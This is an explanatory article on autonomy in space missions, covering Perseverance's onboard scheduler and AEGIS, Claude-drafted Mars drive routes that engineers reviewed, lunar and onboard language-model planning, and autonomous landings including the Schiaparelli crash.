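Engineers tested each of the Perseverance planner's abilities separately, in 32 groups of tests that covered 154 requirements. In one test, the third of five activities could run only if the first had succeeded. The engineers made the first activity fail, and the planner correctly dropped the third. The fourth still ran, because it required the third to have either finished or never been scheduled. If it had required the third to finish, one failure could have cancelled the rest of the day's activities.

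Most tests used a simulator that ran the rover's actual software at six to eight times normal speed. The engineers also used the rover's twin on Earth, which has the same computer and working motors. They found and resolved 57 problems, some by changing the software and others by giving operators a new rule. Several of the most serious problems involved heating. The planner has to predict how long a cold motor will take to warm up, combine the heating for neighbouring activities and sometimes keep heaters on while the rover's main computer sleeps.

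The team dropped a formal Monte Carlo campaign, which would have run the planner under large numbers of randomly varied conditions. Reich and Chien explain that the team used real flight plans and data instead, although random tests would have been critical if the planner had been in use at landing. Real plans are good evidence of how the planner performs on ordinary sols, but weaker evidence of how it would handle rare combinations of faults that Perseverance had not yet met.

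The planner took control on Mars in stages, over three trials between May and July 2023. In the first, it ran the rover for about half an hour, using dummy activities that moved nothing. The second added relay passes, heating and sleep. In the third, the planner ran real activities for a whole sol. More than 150 members of the mission took a course on the new system, and in August they rehearsed a full planning cycle with the twin rover.

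At first, the planner could shift activities and change their length, but it had to keep them in order. By May 2024, it could also change the order, extend drives and add optional activities. The team left several other features switched off because they were not worth the testing they would need.

Other software limits the effects of a mistake by the planner. Before the planner can put the rover to sleep, it has to send a request to the same program that handles commands from Earth, and that program checks that the rover will not miss a relay pass. Separate monitors track the temperature, power and battery, and can still put the rover into a safe state.

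The team also agreed in advance that it would have reason to go back to the master sequence if planning shifts on Earth stayed longer than eight hours or if there was any trouble with heating. According to the written criteria, the team would probably switch back if the heating "so much as looks at us weirdly".

### Faults on Mars

Gaines lists five reports of flaws in the planner's flight software from its first year. In two of these cases, the rover missed an activity. In one, an activity was left out of the schedule, partly because of the software. In the other, the rover rejected a plan that people had activated in an unusual way, through a relay orbiter. The planner remained in use after both incidents.

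Waldram's broader count includes problems with tools and procedures on Earth. By March 2025, Simple Planner had been involved in 25 of the mission's 159 anomaly reports since the handover. People caught most of these problems before they reached the rover.

No fault has forced the mission to return to a fixed timetable, but operators have chosen one in some situations. They used the master sequence, the rover's simplest timetable, during its longest break from human control, from 8 November to 1 December 2023, when Mars passed behind the Sun as seen from Earth and radio contact became unreliable. The rover could work without contact using either the master sequence or the planner, but the planner used time and energy better. Operators also use the master sequence when they update the flight software or when the rover is in safe mode.

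### Can operators predict what it will do?

With a master sequence, operators knew before sending a plan when each activity would start. The planner removes that certainty. If each of ten activities can end early, on time or late, there are 59,049 possible combinations (3¹⁰), even before counting failures. *Mars 2020 Simple Planner Mission Systems Engineering* (Hazelrig, Biehl and colleagues, 2025) describes an original idea of checking every possible outcome, or simulating the "multiverse". The team settled for simulating the most likely outcome and dealing with problems as they arose.

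The team's justification is that most of the combinations hardly differ in practice, because cameras usually need daylight, several instruments share the same arm or mast, and people specify which activities have to come first. The team also avoids writing plans that could lead to very different sols. The rover might take a picture earlier than expected, but it would not drill a rock when asked to drive. On Earth, a planning tool uses the same scheduling method to predict the timetable, and a simulator runs the flight software on the finished plan.

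This makes the outcome predictable enough for planning the next sol, but the rover can still skip an activity for a reason that is hard to see, even when nothing has broken. Suppose an observation has to start between 12:00 and 12:10, and the planner allows 20 minutes to heat the instrument, starting at 11:40. If the instrument is colder than expected and needs 35 minutes, it will not be ready until 12:15, and the rover will skip the observation.

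To prevent this, a tool on Earth looks for heated activities with less than 15 minutes of flexibility. It adds a helper activity that wakes the rover and starts the heating 20 minutes sooner. In the example, the instrument would be ready at 11:55. This uses extra energy, offsetting some of the energy the planner saves.

Experienced operators also had to get used to a planner that does not look for the best schedule. A person might delay an activity until the afternoon, when it needs less heating, but the planner usually starts it as early as it can. Hazelrig and colleagues recommend telling people to expect this and giving them tools to narrow an activity's time window if an early start would waste energy. They admit that some of the software's workarounds for heating are invisible to users, so the rover sometimes seems not to "obey the laws of physics". The mission was also still using three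 inconsistent power models.

For the first six months or so, a specialist in the planner joined the teams that wrote plans and checked results. When a schedule still looks strange, engineers can run the same scheduling code on Earth with the rover's recorded data and follow each step. This can explain a decision afterwards, but it does not help operators predict one accurately beforehand.

Scientists worried instead that debugging the new system would take time away from research. The developers met with the instrument teams every week for several months before the handover and told the teams they would keep control of their observations. The results so far support the developers, although nearly all the published evidence comes from people who built or run the system. Some of the scientific benefits came from the timing itself. SHERLOC, an instrument on the rover's arm that looks for minerals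 and organic compounds, works best within a narrow range of temperatures. The planner has improved SHERLOC's measurements by heating it according to its actual temperature. But SHERLOC tolerates little variation in its heating, so the team had to make special arrangements for it.

### AEGIS: choosing a rock before people see it

The planner can schedule the study of a rock but can't choose which one. After a drive, this can leave the rover with time and energy but no target, because people have not yet seen its new surroundings. AEGIS (Autonomous Exploration for Gathering Increased Science) lets the rover choose a rock.

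JPL's engineers proposed AEGIS and an onboard scheduler in 2007, but the rover mission of the time accepted only AEGIS. Hazelrig and colleagues date its first use to 2010 on Opportunity, followed by Curiosity in 2016 and Perseverance in 2022. On Perseverance, it aims SuperCam, a mast instrument that fires a laser at a rock and determines its composition from the light of the glowing vapour. NASA's *SuperCam Gains New Artificial Intelligence Capabilities with AEGIS Upgrade* dates the first use on Perseverance to 18 May 2022, when the laser hit a line of ten points on a rock that the software had picked. Raymond Francis of JPL told EnterpriseAI (2021) that the system was a stepwise upgrade from Curiosity's.

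AEGIS takes a picture and looks for closed outlines that might be rocks. It measures properties such as size, shape and brightness, discards rocks that do not meet the scientists' requirements, and ranks the rest. Then it aims the instrument at the winner. Suppose the scientists want the brightest rock that is at least 5 centimetres across and no more than 7 metres away, and they rate brightness from 0 to 1:

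| Rock | Width | Distance | Brightness | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 12 cm | 3 m | 0.4 | Second choice |
| B | 4 cm | 3 m | 0.9 | Too small |
| C | 8 cm | 5 m | 0.8 | Chosen |
| D | 20 cm | 11 m | 0.9 | Too far away |

The software does not have to understand how the rocks formed, because the scientists have already decided that bright rocks are worth studying at this site. They can specify a different kind of target at the next site.

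*AI actually flying on spacecraft today is a narrow fix* (Brown, 2026) reports that in Curiosity's early use of AEGIS, the software picked the kind of material the scientists had asked for 93% of the time. Without AEGIS, they would have had to aim the laser in a fixed direction after a drive, and would have hit that material only about 24% of the time. The comparison is a good argument for using AEGIS when people have not seen the site, but it doesn't show whether AEGIS chooses as well as a geologist who has studied the pictures.

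Brown describes such systems as narrow solutions to a shortage of communication. That description fits AEGIS well, because most of the wait for new instructions comes from relay passes and planning. If AEGIS chooses a poor target, the rover loses only a little time and energy and can study another rock later.

Perseverance has further autonomy when it uses PIXL, an instrument on its arm that scans a small patch of rock with X-rays. Digital Trends' *How NASA is using AI on the Perseverance rover* describes three years of tests in which the rover searched for particular minerals by itself. When PIXL's software finds a mineral that scientists have specified, the instrument can measure that spot for longer. People still choose the rock and decide where to place the arm.

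People on Earth also make the decisions that are harder to undo, such as which rocks to drill. Perseverance carries only 43 sample tubes, and it cannot easily return to a site once it has driven several kilometres away. In July 2024, on sol 1215, it drilled a rock named Cheyava Falls, whose features might be traces of ancient microbes. The On Board Planner was running the rover's schedule that day, but scientists had chosen the rock.

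## Mars drives planned by a language model on Earth

On 8 and 10 December 2025 (sols 1707 and 1709), Perseverance drove 210 and 246 metres along the rim of Jezero Crater on routes drafted largely by Claude. Claude, a language model made by the American company Anthropic, was trained on huge amounts of text and images and can write text and computer code. Unlike AutoNav, the On Board Planner and AEGIS, which run on the rover, Claude ran on Earth and finished its work before the commands left for Mars.

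### From orbital pictures to commands

JPL's *NASA’s Perseverance Rover Completes First AI-Planned Drive on Mars* (2026) and Anthropic's *Claude AI Powers NASA's First AI-Planned Mars Rover Drive* describe the process:

1. JPL's engineers gave Claude data and lessons from their years of driving the rover. Anthropic says the model needed this context before it could place waypoints effectively.
2. Claude analysed pictures from HiRISE, a camera on the Mars Reconnaissance Orbiter, together with data on slopes. It picked out features such as bedrock, boulder fields and sand ripples.
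3. It strung ten-metre segments together into a path with waypoints.
4. It looked for weaknesses in its own draft and revised the waypoints.
5. It wrote the drive as commands in Rover Markup Language.
6. The engineers ran the commands through a simulation of the rover.
7. They reviewed the plan, made some changes and sent it to Mars.

Rover Markup Language is a text format that JPL developed for Spirit and Opportunity. The rovers do not read it directly. For Curiosity, a server on Earth converts each text file into binary commands and keeps both versions, according to *Rapid Diagnostics of Onboard Sequences*. Human drivers use the same format, so the engineers could read and edit Claude's commands and put them through the usual checks.

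Such checks catch human mistakes too. *The Best of Both Worlds*, by Maxwell, Cooper and colleagues, reports that the drivers of Spirit and Opportunity prepared 100 to 500 commands per rover on a typical day. One driver typed 0.1 instead of 1.0 for the speed of the arm, and the simulation revealed the mistake by showing the arm moving very slowly.

Perseverance's planners write fewer commands by hand. They click on a 3D map to place waypoints, and a program generates the commands (Verma, Maimone and colleagues, 2023, *Results from the First Year and a Half of Mars 2020*). Claude therefore probably saved them little typing. It would have saved them more work in studying the terrain and choosing the waypoints.

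### What the simulation can catch

JPL says its engineers verified more than 500,000 variables before sending the commands. That figure probably refers to the amount of data that describes the rover, not the number of times the route was tested. The planners' everyday simulator, SSim, runs the rover's real flight software on a model of the terrain. It starts from the rover's current settings, which Verma and colleagues put at several hundred thousand variables.

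The planners ran about 60 simulations a day. Each took roughly 20 seconds, so the planners could test a change almost immediately, whoever proposed it.

The simulation can show that a command is faulty or that a route tilts the rover too far, but it is less reliable about sand. On sol 548, Perseverance began a 200-metre drive and stopped after 20 metres because its wheels were slipping by 65.5% on a sand ripple. It had crossed the same spot four months earlier with much less slip.

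### What the engineers changed

Anthropic reports that Claude's routes needed only minor changes. In one place, the route ran through a narrow corridor between sand ripples. Ground-level pictures that Claude had not seen showed the ripples more clearly, so the drivers divided the route more precisely there.

Images from the orbital camera HiRISE have a resolution of 25 centimetres at best, according to Verma and colleagues, so a rock 50 centimetres across covers about four pixels. That is enough to recognise a field of boulders, but not to judge every rock in it.

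People also planned the beginning of the second drive, using the rover's own pictures of the ground ahead, according to NASA's *Mapping Perseverance’s Route With AI*. JPL's statement that the AI created the route "without the input of human route planners" is therefore an overstatement.

### What AutoNav decided on Mars

Claude's waypoints set the rover's approximate route, and AutoNav chose the exact path between them as usual. An animation in JPL's *Visualizing Perseverance's AI-Planned Drive on Mars* shows the alternative paths AutoNav evaluated as the rover moved.

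| Decision | Who or what made it | Information used |
|---|---|---|
| First stretch of the second drive | Rover drivers | Pictures from the rover |
| Most of the route and its waypoints | Claude, on Earth | Orbital pictures and slope data |
| Finer division beside the ripples | Rover drivers | Pictures from the ground |
| Whether to send the plan | JPL's engineers | The simulation and their own review |
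| Exact path between waypoints | AutoNav, on Mars | A height map made during the drive |

Only the last of these decisions had to be made on Mars. A signal took 20 minutes each way, and at its average speed on the second drive, the rover covered about 66 metres in the 40 minutes a signal needed for a round trip.

### Saving labour, not signal time

*NASA tests AI route planning for Perseverance rover drives on Mars* (Buntz, 2026) gives the time lag between Earth and Mars as the reason for the test. The lag explains why someone has to plan the route in advance, but not why a language model should do it. People had planned rover routes on Mars for 28 years with the same lag, and could still do so if Mars were twice as far away. Having Claude draft the waypoints saves the planners work, and would save just as much if signals arrived instantly.

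Claude replaced human labour. The engineers estimate that using it this way would halve route-planning time. If route planning took two of the six hours that people spend on a sol's plan, for example, the team would finish an hour sooner. The rover would start sooner only if the team would otherwise have missed the next chance to send commands.

Anthropic expects the saved time to allow more drives. That would be true when the planners' time limits driving, but often daylight, energy or a long stop to study rocks limits it instead.

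The planners' time has become scarcer. Maimone and colleagues report that 25 people, or 53.2% of the team, left Perseverance's robotic operations team between September 2024 and December 2025, which implies a team of 47 at the start. Seven left for other companies, five were laid off, four went because of budget cuts, and the rest left for other reasons, including a change in the work-from-home policy. JPL replaced only 40% of those who left. If nothing else changed, about 32 people remained (47 − 25 + 10).

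New planners cannot fill the gap quickly because they train half-time for about a year. In 2023, an ordinary weekday shift needed three planners.

It is unclear whether JPL turned to Claude because it was short of people. Verma mentions "minimizing operator workload" as a goal, but JPL did not mention the departures in its announcement. Maimone and colleagues cover the period of the two drives without mentioning Claude. The shortage makes the saving more valuable, whether or not it prompted the test.

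The saving is also limited because someone has to check the route. Anthropic lists less time spent on training as a benefit. But it took experienced drivers to see that the corridor between the ripples needed more care, and a team that trained fewer drivers would find it harder to catch such problems.

### How much two drives can show

Both drives succeeded, but so do most of Perseverance's drives. In the first 562 sols, 148 of 169 drives succeeded (88%). If Claude's routes succeeded at the same rate, the chance of two successes in a row would be 77% (0.88²). If only half of its routes succeeded, the chance would still be 25%.

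AutoNav makes the result harder to interpret because it can steer around rocks that the route planner missed. The distances were not exceptional for Perseverance, which had driven more than 219 metres on 37 sols by August 2025.

The accounts of the test come from JPL and Anthropic, which ran it together, and neither compares Claude's routes with routes that people drew for the same ground. In a fair comparison, people and Claude would plan the same drives separately, and reviewers would judge the routes without knowing who had planned them. It would also include the time spent preparing Claude's data and correcting its mistakes. Without such a comparison, the estimate that planning time would halve is only the engineers' informed judgement.

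In the test, a general-purpose language model produced routes that experienced drivers were willing to send to a working rover after small changes. The test does not seem to have changed normal practice yet. In October 2026, NASA still described Perseverance's waypoints as "selected by rover planners on Earth".

### A language model for planning on the Moon

Researchers are also developing a language-model assistant for lunar missions like VIPER, where the communication delay is only seconds. *Large Language Model Explainability for Planning Lunar Rover Trajectories under Uncertainty* (Ho, Adang and colleagues, 2026) describes the assistant, which explains plans but does not make them. NASA's VIPER mission supported the work.

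A conventional planning program chooses three drilling sites from ten candidates and finds a route that fits into 24 hours. Each hole takes 5.5 hours to drill, so the three holes leave 7.5 hours for driving and surveying. Scientists can then ask the assistant about the plan or have it run the planner again under different conditions. In one example, the original plan took 20.15 hours before the planner added detours for surveying. Visiting the sites in a different order took 24.45 hours, 27 minutes over the limit.

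The researchers tested the assistant with two language models, each graded by the other. With GPT-5.4, 90.9% of the assistant's answers were faithful to the planner's results, compared with 26.7% when the model had no access to the planner or the mission's documents. With Claude Opus 4.8, the assistant's figure was 65.3%. On a separate measure of task completion, the two versions scored 46.8% and 52.6%. Scientists would still need to check the assistant's answers, although a wrong explanation would not by itself change the rover's route.

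### Could the rover run the model itself?

Matt Wallace, who manages JPL's Exploration Systems Office, has suggested putting such systems aboard rovers, helicopters and drones. Perseverance would have difficulty running them because its radiation-resistant main processors operate at only 133 megahertz.

A small language model might have a billion parameters (the numbers it learned in training) and need two calculations per parameter for each word it writes. At one calculation per clock cycle, a rover's main processor would take about 15 seconds per word. A 500-word route would take about two hours, even if the processor had enough memory and ran nothing else.

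The phone processor that Perseverance uses to find its position on the map is more than 20 times as fast, so it might write the same route in about six minutes. But it has only 2 gigabytes of memory, and a model with 8 billion parameters would need 4 gigabytes even at half a byte per parameter.

Engineers have also found at least 46 faulty bits in that memory. These bits can change from 1 to 0 within seconds, and the errors become more frequent as the processor gets warmer. If one of them held part of a parameter, a value of 12 (1100 in binary) could turn into 4 (0100). The engineers have blocked off the parts of memory with known faults. They could also run a language model twice and compare the results, as they do with the position software. That would take twice as long, and both runs could still give the same wrong answer if they used the same damaged value.

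A model on board could also just judge the terrain instead of planning a whole route. In *OWLS*, Ku, Tevere and colleagues (2026) do this from a single camera image with a vision-language model, which can interpret pictures as well as text. Someone describes in words what safe terrain looks like, and the model scores every pixel by how well it matches. Other software turns the scores into a map of suitable speeds and plans the fastest path. The researchers tested this with a real rover on Earth and with simulated rovers on 200 artificial Martian and lunar landscapes.

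This could help AutoNav with soft ground, but appearance can mislead. Perseverance's planners expected an easy drive up a hill called Summerland Trail in 2024, partly because the ground looked like ground that rovers had crossed without trouble. It was so loose that many of the drives ended early.

For route planning, an onboard model would be most useful when the rover reached the end of its route with daylight left. It could use the rover's latest pictures, including the ground-level views that Claude lacked, to draft the next stretch at once. But people could not review that stretch before the rover drove it unless the rover waited for a relay pass and another planning shift, and then the onboard model would save almost no time.

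## Landings and asteroid touchdowns without human control

A lander falling through an atmosphere cannot stop and wait for instructions, as a rover on doubtful ground can, because it will reach the surface within minutes. Software therefore has to make every decision on the way down. A spacecraft descending to a small asteroid can still abort, since gravity there is so weak that a short push from its thrusters takes it away again.

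### Perseverance's descent against the clock

When Perseverance landed in Jezero Crater on 18 February 2021, a radio signal took 11 minutes and 22 seconds to reach Earth. The descent took just under seven minutes. The table is based on the predicted schedule in Gebhardt (2021), *NASA, Perseverance in epicly successful entry, descent, and landing at Jezero Crater*. Times are in minutes and seconds after the capsule entered the atmosphere.

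| Event | Altitude | Time on Mars | Signal reaches Earth | Earliest reply reaches Mars |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Entry into the atmosphere | 131 km | 0:00 | 11:22 | 22:44 |
| Parachute opens | 11.8 km | 4:03 | 15:25 | 26:47 |
| Heat shield drops away | 9.7 km | 4:24 | 15:46 | 27:08 |
| Camera starts to look for landmarks | 4.3 km | 5:24 | 16:46 | 28:08 |
| Software has found its position | 3.6 km | 5:31 | 16:53 | 28:15 |
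| Parachute released, engines start | 2.1 km | 5:49 | 17:11 | 28:33 |
| Touchdown | 0 km | 6:49 | 18:11 | 29:33 |

Perseverance had been on the ground for four and a half minutes when Earth received the signal that it had entered the atmosphere. To reach the rover before touchdown, a command would have had to leave Earth at least four and a half minutes before entry, and the people sending it would have been looking at data already 11 minutes old.

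The capsule entered the atmosphere at about 19,500 km/h and steered with small thrusters. Software opened the parachute based on the remaining distance to the target, rather than at a fixed time. The capsule was then moving at about 420 metres a second, so opening the parachute a second late could have made it overshoot by up to 400 metres.

### Matching pictures to a map

Until the camera started to look for landmarks, the lander's estimate of its position could be wrong by as much as 3.2 km. Terrain-relative navigation reduced this error by comparing pictures of the ground with a map on board. JPL's *Terrain Relative Navigation* and Johnson (2021), in *Mars 2020 Lander Vision System*, describe the steps:

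1. The software uses the lander's estimated height and tilt to stretch each picture to the scale and orientation of the map.
2. It picks out small patches with distinctive patterns of light and dark.
3. It slides each patch across part of the map and finds where the patterns agree best.
4. It throws out matches that disagree with the others.
5. It calculates which position of the lander would explain the remaining matches, and combines this with measurements of the lander's motion.

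If the lander is 4 km up and a crater on the map appears 10 degrees east of straight down, the crater is 4,000 × tan 10°, or about 705 metres, east of the lander. A tilt error of 1 degree would shift the answer by about 70 metres, but the lander can calculate both its tilt and its position from several landmarks. Comparing landmarks also helps catch mistakes. If four of them place the lander 900 metres east of its expected position and a fifth places it 2 km west, the fifth is probably a false match.

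The software searched in two stages to save time. First it matched 15 patches from three pictures to a coarse map, searching an area about 12 km across for each patch. This gave a rough position, so the software could switch to a finer map and match up to 150 patches per picture, each within an area only 600 metres across. Each patch had about 7,400 possible positions in the second search, compared with about 800,000 in the first, so the computer could process a new picture every second.

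JPL expected the system to find the lander's position to within 40 metres in less than 10 seconds. The lander had to touch down within 60 metres of the chosen spot. *Assessment of M2020 Terrain Relative Landing Accuracy*, by Chen, Casoliva and colleagues (2021), reports that shortly before the landing engineers predicted an error of 33 metres, and that pictures taken afterwards showed an error of 5 metres. This error is the distance from the spot the software picked during the descent, so it is evidence that the navigation was accurate, not that the spot was well chosen.

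### People had already marked the safe ground

The software used the pictures to work out where it was, although Gebhardt describes the computer as looking for shadows that would indicate cliffs and boulders. People had marked the dangers before launch, using orbital pictures to identify or infer cliffs, rocks and inescapable dune fields, as Zheng, Shamah and colleagues (2022) explain in *Mars 2020 Lander Vision System Flight Performance*. Perseverance carried the result as a hazard map, and was the first Mars rover to do so, according to the US Geological Survey, which supplied some of the terrain data.

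*Mars 2020 Perseverance EDL GNC Safe Target Selection Reconstruction* (Dutta, Way and colleagues, 2021) describes the software that made the final choice of landing target. It picked a safe target from the map that the lander could still reach. The lander could move its touchdown point by at most 600 metres. The software could not have avoided a dangerous rock that was missing from the map.

People had also limited the conditions. Shadows change during the day, so a picture taken with the Sun in a different position might not match the map. Johnson gives a range of 25 to 55 degrees for the Sun's height above the horizon, and limits on the lander's speed, its tilt and the slope of the ground.

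In NASA's *Impact Story*, Swati Mohan of JPL puts the chance of a safe landing at Jezero at 80 to 85% without terrain-relative navigation and 99% with it. If the camera system had failed, the lander would have continued its descent without it.

The delay made it impossible for people on Earth to choose the landing spot, but even without a delay they would have had very little time. The lander's software had about 25 seconds between its first picture and the release of the parachute. A person in orbit around Mars would have had a nearly live picture, but only those 25 seconds to find the lander's position on a map and choose a target. Apollo astronauts did the same job on the Moon by looking out of the window for landmarks and steering around craters, so a person on board can do it, given enough fuel and time.

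### Asteroid landings that can be called off

Japan's Hayabusa2 touched the asteroid Ryugu twice in 2019, and NASA's OSIRIS-REx touched Bennu on 20 October 2020. Both spacecraft collected material within seconds and left. Their signals took longer to reach Earth than Perseverance's, but the spacecraft came down so slowly that people could follow most of the descent.

| | Hayabusa2 at Ryugu | OSIRIS-REx at Bennu |
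|---|---|---|
| One-way light time | about 17 to 20 minutes | 18.5 minutes |
| Human approval | "Go" decision on the day before the second touchdown | "Go" command on the morning of the touchdown |
| Last data that people could act on | from at least 33 to 40 minutes before contact | from at least 37 minutes before contact |
| Automatic retreat | if it could not measure its height reliably, for example | if it was too likely to touch dangerous ground |
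| Result | two touchdowns, about 1 m from the target | one touchdown, within 1 m of the target |

The third row gives the signal's round-trip time. People could not respond in time to anything that happened less than one round trip before touchdown, even if they decided instantly.

Hayabusa2 started each descent from about 20 km up. *Japan's asteroid probe Hayabusa2 set for final touchdown* (Hasegawa, 2019) reports that Japan's space agency JAXA approved the second touchdown at 9:58 on 10 July, a day before contact. Controllers on Earth helped to navigate for most of the descent. The first descent, in February, started about five hours late, and the spacecraft made up the time by descending at 90 centimetres a second instead of 40, according to The Planetary Society's *Hayabusa2 touches down*. Even at the higher speed, it dropped only about 2 km during a signal's round trip, which left time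 for several corrections.

Nearer the surface, Hayabusa2 slowed to about 10 centimetres a second. At that speed, it would cover the last 200 to 240 metres in the time a signal takes to reach Earth and return. At a height of about 45 metres, its camera had to find a reflective marker that the spacecraft had dropped on Ryugu months earlier. Once the camera found the marker, the software guided the rest of the descent. For the first touchdown, people had chosen an area 6 metres wide, about 6 metres from the marker.

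The automatic retreat had already worked in rehearsal. In September 2018, Hayabusa2 was supposed to descend to 60 metres but turned back at about 600 because its laser altimeter had trouble detecting reflections from Ryugu's very dark surface. Lakdawalla (2018) reports in *Hayabusa2 stops short of close approach on first touchdown rehearsal* that the spacecraft returned unharmed to its waiting position. The team could then adjust the settings and try again. The spacecraft aborted another descent in May 2019.

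After Hayabusa2's first touchdown, people had months to decide whether to risk a second. In its *Hayabusa2 reporter briefing* (2019), JAXA judged that the spacecraft already had enough material. Some of the optical sensors on its underside were also receiving less light than before, so another descent needed careful study. JAXA postponed the decision until after the spacecraft had fired a projectile into Ryugu to make a crater.

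### How a map replaced a human veto at Bennu

OSIRIS-REx's designers had expected broad areas of fine gravel on Bennu and planned to land within 25 metres of a target, but boulders covered the asteroid. *Revisiting OSIRIS-REx Touch-and-Go (TAG) Performance Given the Realities of Asteroid Bennu* (Berry, Getzandanner and colleagues) puts the largest safe areas at no more than 8 metres in radius. *OSIRIS-REx Operational Key Decision Points* (Burns and Lauretta, 2025) gives a radius of only 4 metres. The spacecraft might miss a safe area that small even if everything worked.

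The OSIRIS-REx mission's *OSIRIS-REx Begins its Countdown to TAG* explains that the signal delay prevented controllers from watching the descent live and calling it off if the spacecraft drifted towards a boulder. Controllers instead sent all the commands in advance, then a final "go" at 7:29 a.m. Colorado time (NASA, 2020).

After leaving orbit, the spacecraft coasted for about four hours to a point 125 metres above the site. This path was passively safe, meaning that the spacecraft would miss Bennu if the next engine burn failed. It then fired its thrusters to head for the surface. Ten minutes later, at 50 metres, it fired them again to match the asteroid's rotation. It descended from there at 10 centimetres a second and touched Bennu about eight minutes later, at about the time news of the first burn reached Earth.

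OSIRIS-REx found its way by natural feature tracking. Its software compared pictures of boulders and craters with a catalogue that people had prepared, much as Perseverance's did, but over hours instead of seconds. It combined each picture with its own prediction, using a method called a Kalman filter. In one dimension, the calculation is

new position = predicted position + K × (position from picture − predicted position)

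K = p² / (p² + m²)

where p is the uncertainty of the prediction and m that of the picture. Suppose a picture is accurate to 3 metres. If the prediction is uncertain by 50 metres, K is 0.996 and the software accepts the picture almost completely. If the prediction is uncertain by only 2 metres, K is 0.31, so a picture that puts the spacecraft 6 metres off course shifts the estimate by less than 2 metres. One bad picture late in the descent thus does limited damage.

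The spacecraft used a hazard map to decide whether to abort the touchdown, a decision that a controller would otherwise have made. Engineers had calculated that the spacecraft might tip by up to 25 degrees on contact and then hit a nearby boulder as it backed away, so they marked every patch of the site where this could happen. At a height of 5 metres, the software predicted the point of contact and the probability that it was unsafe. If that probability was above a limit that people had set, the spacecraft would fire its thrusters and leave.

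Berry and colleagues expected the software to predict the contact point to within 1.27 metres (three standard deviations). The table applies this figure to a hazard with a straight edge, assuming people set the limit at 1%.

| Distance from predicted contact to the hazard | Chance of touching the hazard | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 m | 12% | Back away |
| 0.9 m | 1.7% | Back away |
| 1.0 m | 0.9% | Continue |
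| 1.5 m | 0.02% | Continue |

People judged each patch of ground in advance and decided how much risk to accept, so the spacecraft only had to work out which patch it was about to touch. This method could be more consistent than a person deciding in a hurry, but it covered only the dangers that people had thought to map.

The option to retreat also influenced the choice of site. Nightingale had more fine material than the rival site, Osprey, but the spacecraft had up to an 8% chance of turning back there, roughly ten times the chance at Osprey. The mission's planning board was split, but most members preferred Nightingale because a retreat would use up only one attempt, while a touchdown at Osprey might collect too little material. The mission's leaders agreed with the majority.

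Two rehearsals in April and August 2020 tested the tracking and the first burns, and the spacecraft backed away as planned after each. In October, it continued to the surface. *Contact with Bennu! Flight Performance Versus Prediction of OSIRIS-REx TAG Sample Collection* reports that it arrived within 1 metre of the target and collected a sample on the first attempt.

The collecting head still surprised the team by sinking almost half a metre into the surface, and a rock wedged its flap open, which had never happened in tests on Earth. Two days later, pictures showed material leaking out whenever the arm moved. People then took over the decisions. They cancelled a manoeuvre to weigh the sample because it would have shaken out more material, and had the spacecraft seal the head in its return capsule early. The capsule brought back 121.6 grams, just over twice the required 60.

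### Schiaparelli's negative altitude

Schiaparelli, a European test lander, crashed on Mars on 19 October 2016 because its software calculated that the lander was below ground. Tolker-Nielsen, who chaired the inquiry as inspector general of the European Space Agency (ESA), reports its findings in *ExoMars 2016* (2017).

| Seconds after the parachute opened | Event |
|---|---|
| 1 | The lander swings faster than its gyroscopes can measure |
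| 40 | The front heat shield drops away as planned |
| 56 | The radar starts to measure the distance to the ground |
| 83 | The software begins to use the radar despite a failed check |
| 86 | The lander releases its parachute |
| 88 | The thrusters start |
| 91 | The thrusters stop, 3.7 km above the ground |
| 125 | The lander hits the ground at about 540 km/h |

The gyroscopes raised a warning when the lander swung faster than they could measure. While the warning lasted, the software assumed that the lander was turning steadily at the maximum measurable rate, although it was swinging back and forth. Engineers expected the warning to last 15 milliseconds, but it lasted much longer. At 150 degrees a second, for example, the error would grow to about 2 degrees in 15 milliseconds and 165 degrees in 1.1 seconds. The actual error was 165 degrees, so the software calculated that the lander was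 almost upside down.

The radar was working correctly. To get the altitude, the software multiplied the radar's distance by the cosine of the lander's estimated tilt:

altitude = 3.7 km × cos 165° = −3.6 km

This negative altitude also switched off the thrusters. The lander was programmed to stop them once its combined energy from height and speed fell below a set value. Per kilogram, that energy is gh + v²/2. With Martian gravity of 3.7 metres per second squared and a speed of, say, 100 metres per second, the calculation gives −13,200 + 5,000, or −8,200 joules. The true figure would have been about +18,700. The thrusters ran for 3 seconds instead of the planned 30, according to ESA's *Schiaparelli landing investigation completed*.

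The software detected that the radar altitude and the altitude calculated from the motion sensors disagreed for more than five seconds. But its designers had considered only a faulty radar, not an error in the estimated tilt. Since landing was impossible without the radar, they had programmed the software to use it anyway after a time limit.

Nobody on Earth could have corrected the mistake, because the sequence from parachute to impact took 2 minutes and 5 seconds, about a third of the shortest possible round trip for a signal. With an instant link, a person would have had 30 seconds between the radar starting and the parachute releasing. That might have been enough to notice an altitude below ground and block the release, if the display had shown the altitude.

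The inquiry identified four root causes. ESA's parachute model predicted too little swinging. The gyroscope warning lasted too long, and the software handled it badly. Engineers did not examine enough possible failures or provide ways to recover from them. They also accepted the motion sensor from its supplier without measuring how long the warning lasted. The board thought the landing would probably have succeeded if the warning had lasted the expected 15 milliseconds.

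### What still protects a spacecraft when people cannot intervene

After the final go-ahead, a spacecraft depends on precautions that people took earlier, most obviously testing. Engineers tested Perseverance's vision system in computer simulations, in the laboratory with flight hardware, and in flights over real terrain, including a helicopter campaign in Death Valley. They needed all three methods because each can miss something. A simulation can cover thousands of landings, but an error in its model may affect all of them in the same way.

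ESA varied the conditions at random in its simulations of Schiaparelli's descent, but its parachute model left out forces that NASA knew about from experience. When NASA ran its own model after the crash, many cases exceeded the gyroscopes' limit. One of ESA's own simulations before the flight had produced a rotation rate above 150 degrees a second, but the engineers did not follow it up with a worst-case test. The inquiry recommended adding such tests to the random ones. A drop test that ESA had cancelled would not have revealed the problem, because it would have taken place below the speed of sound, and Schiaparelli's parachute opened at twice that speed.

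Comparing sensors helps only if the software responds sensibly when they disagree. The Schiaparelli inquiry proposed simple rules for this, for example that an altitude cannot be negative or change from 3.7 km to below ground in a second. The board believed that the lander could even have used its radar to work out which way was down and might still have landed. A cross-check can also fail if both systems being compared rely on the same faulty data, as happened with DART's collision avoidance, or if the software rejects the correct measurement.

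Conservative rules are easier to write for an asteroid than for Mars. At Ryugu or Bennu, a spacecraft can be programmed to retreat whenever there is doubt. A false alarm then wastes time, which may be limited. After Hayabusa2's retreat in May, Jason Davis (2019) reported that Ryugu was moving closer to the Sun and that its surface could become too hot for a touchdown as early as July. Too many unnecessary retreats could therefore have ended the attempts.

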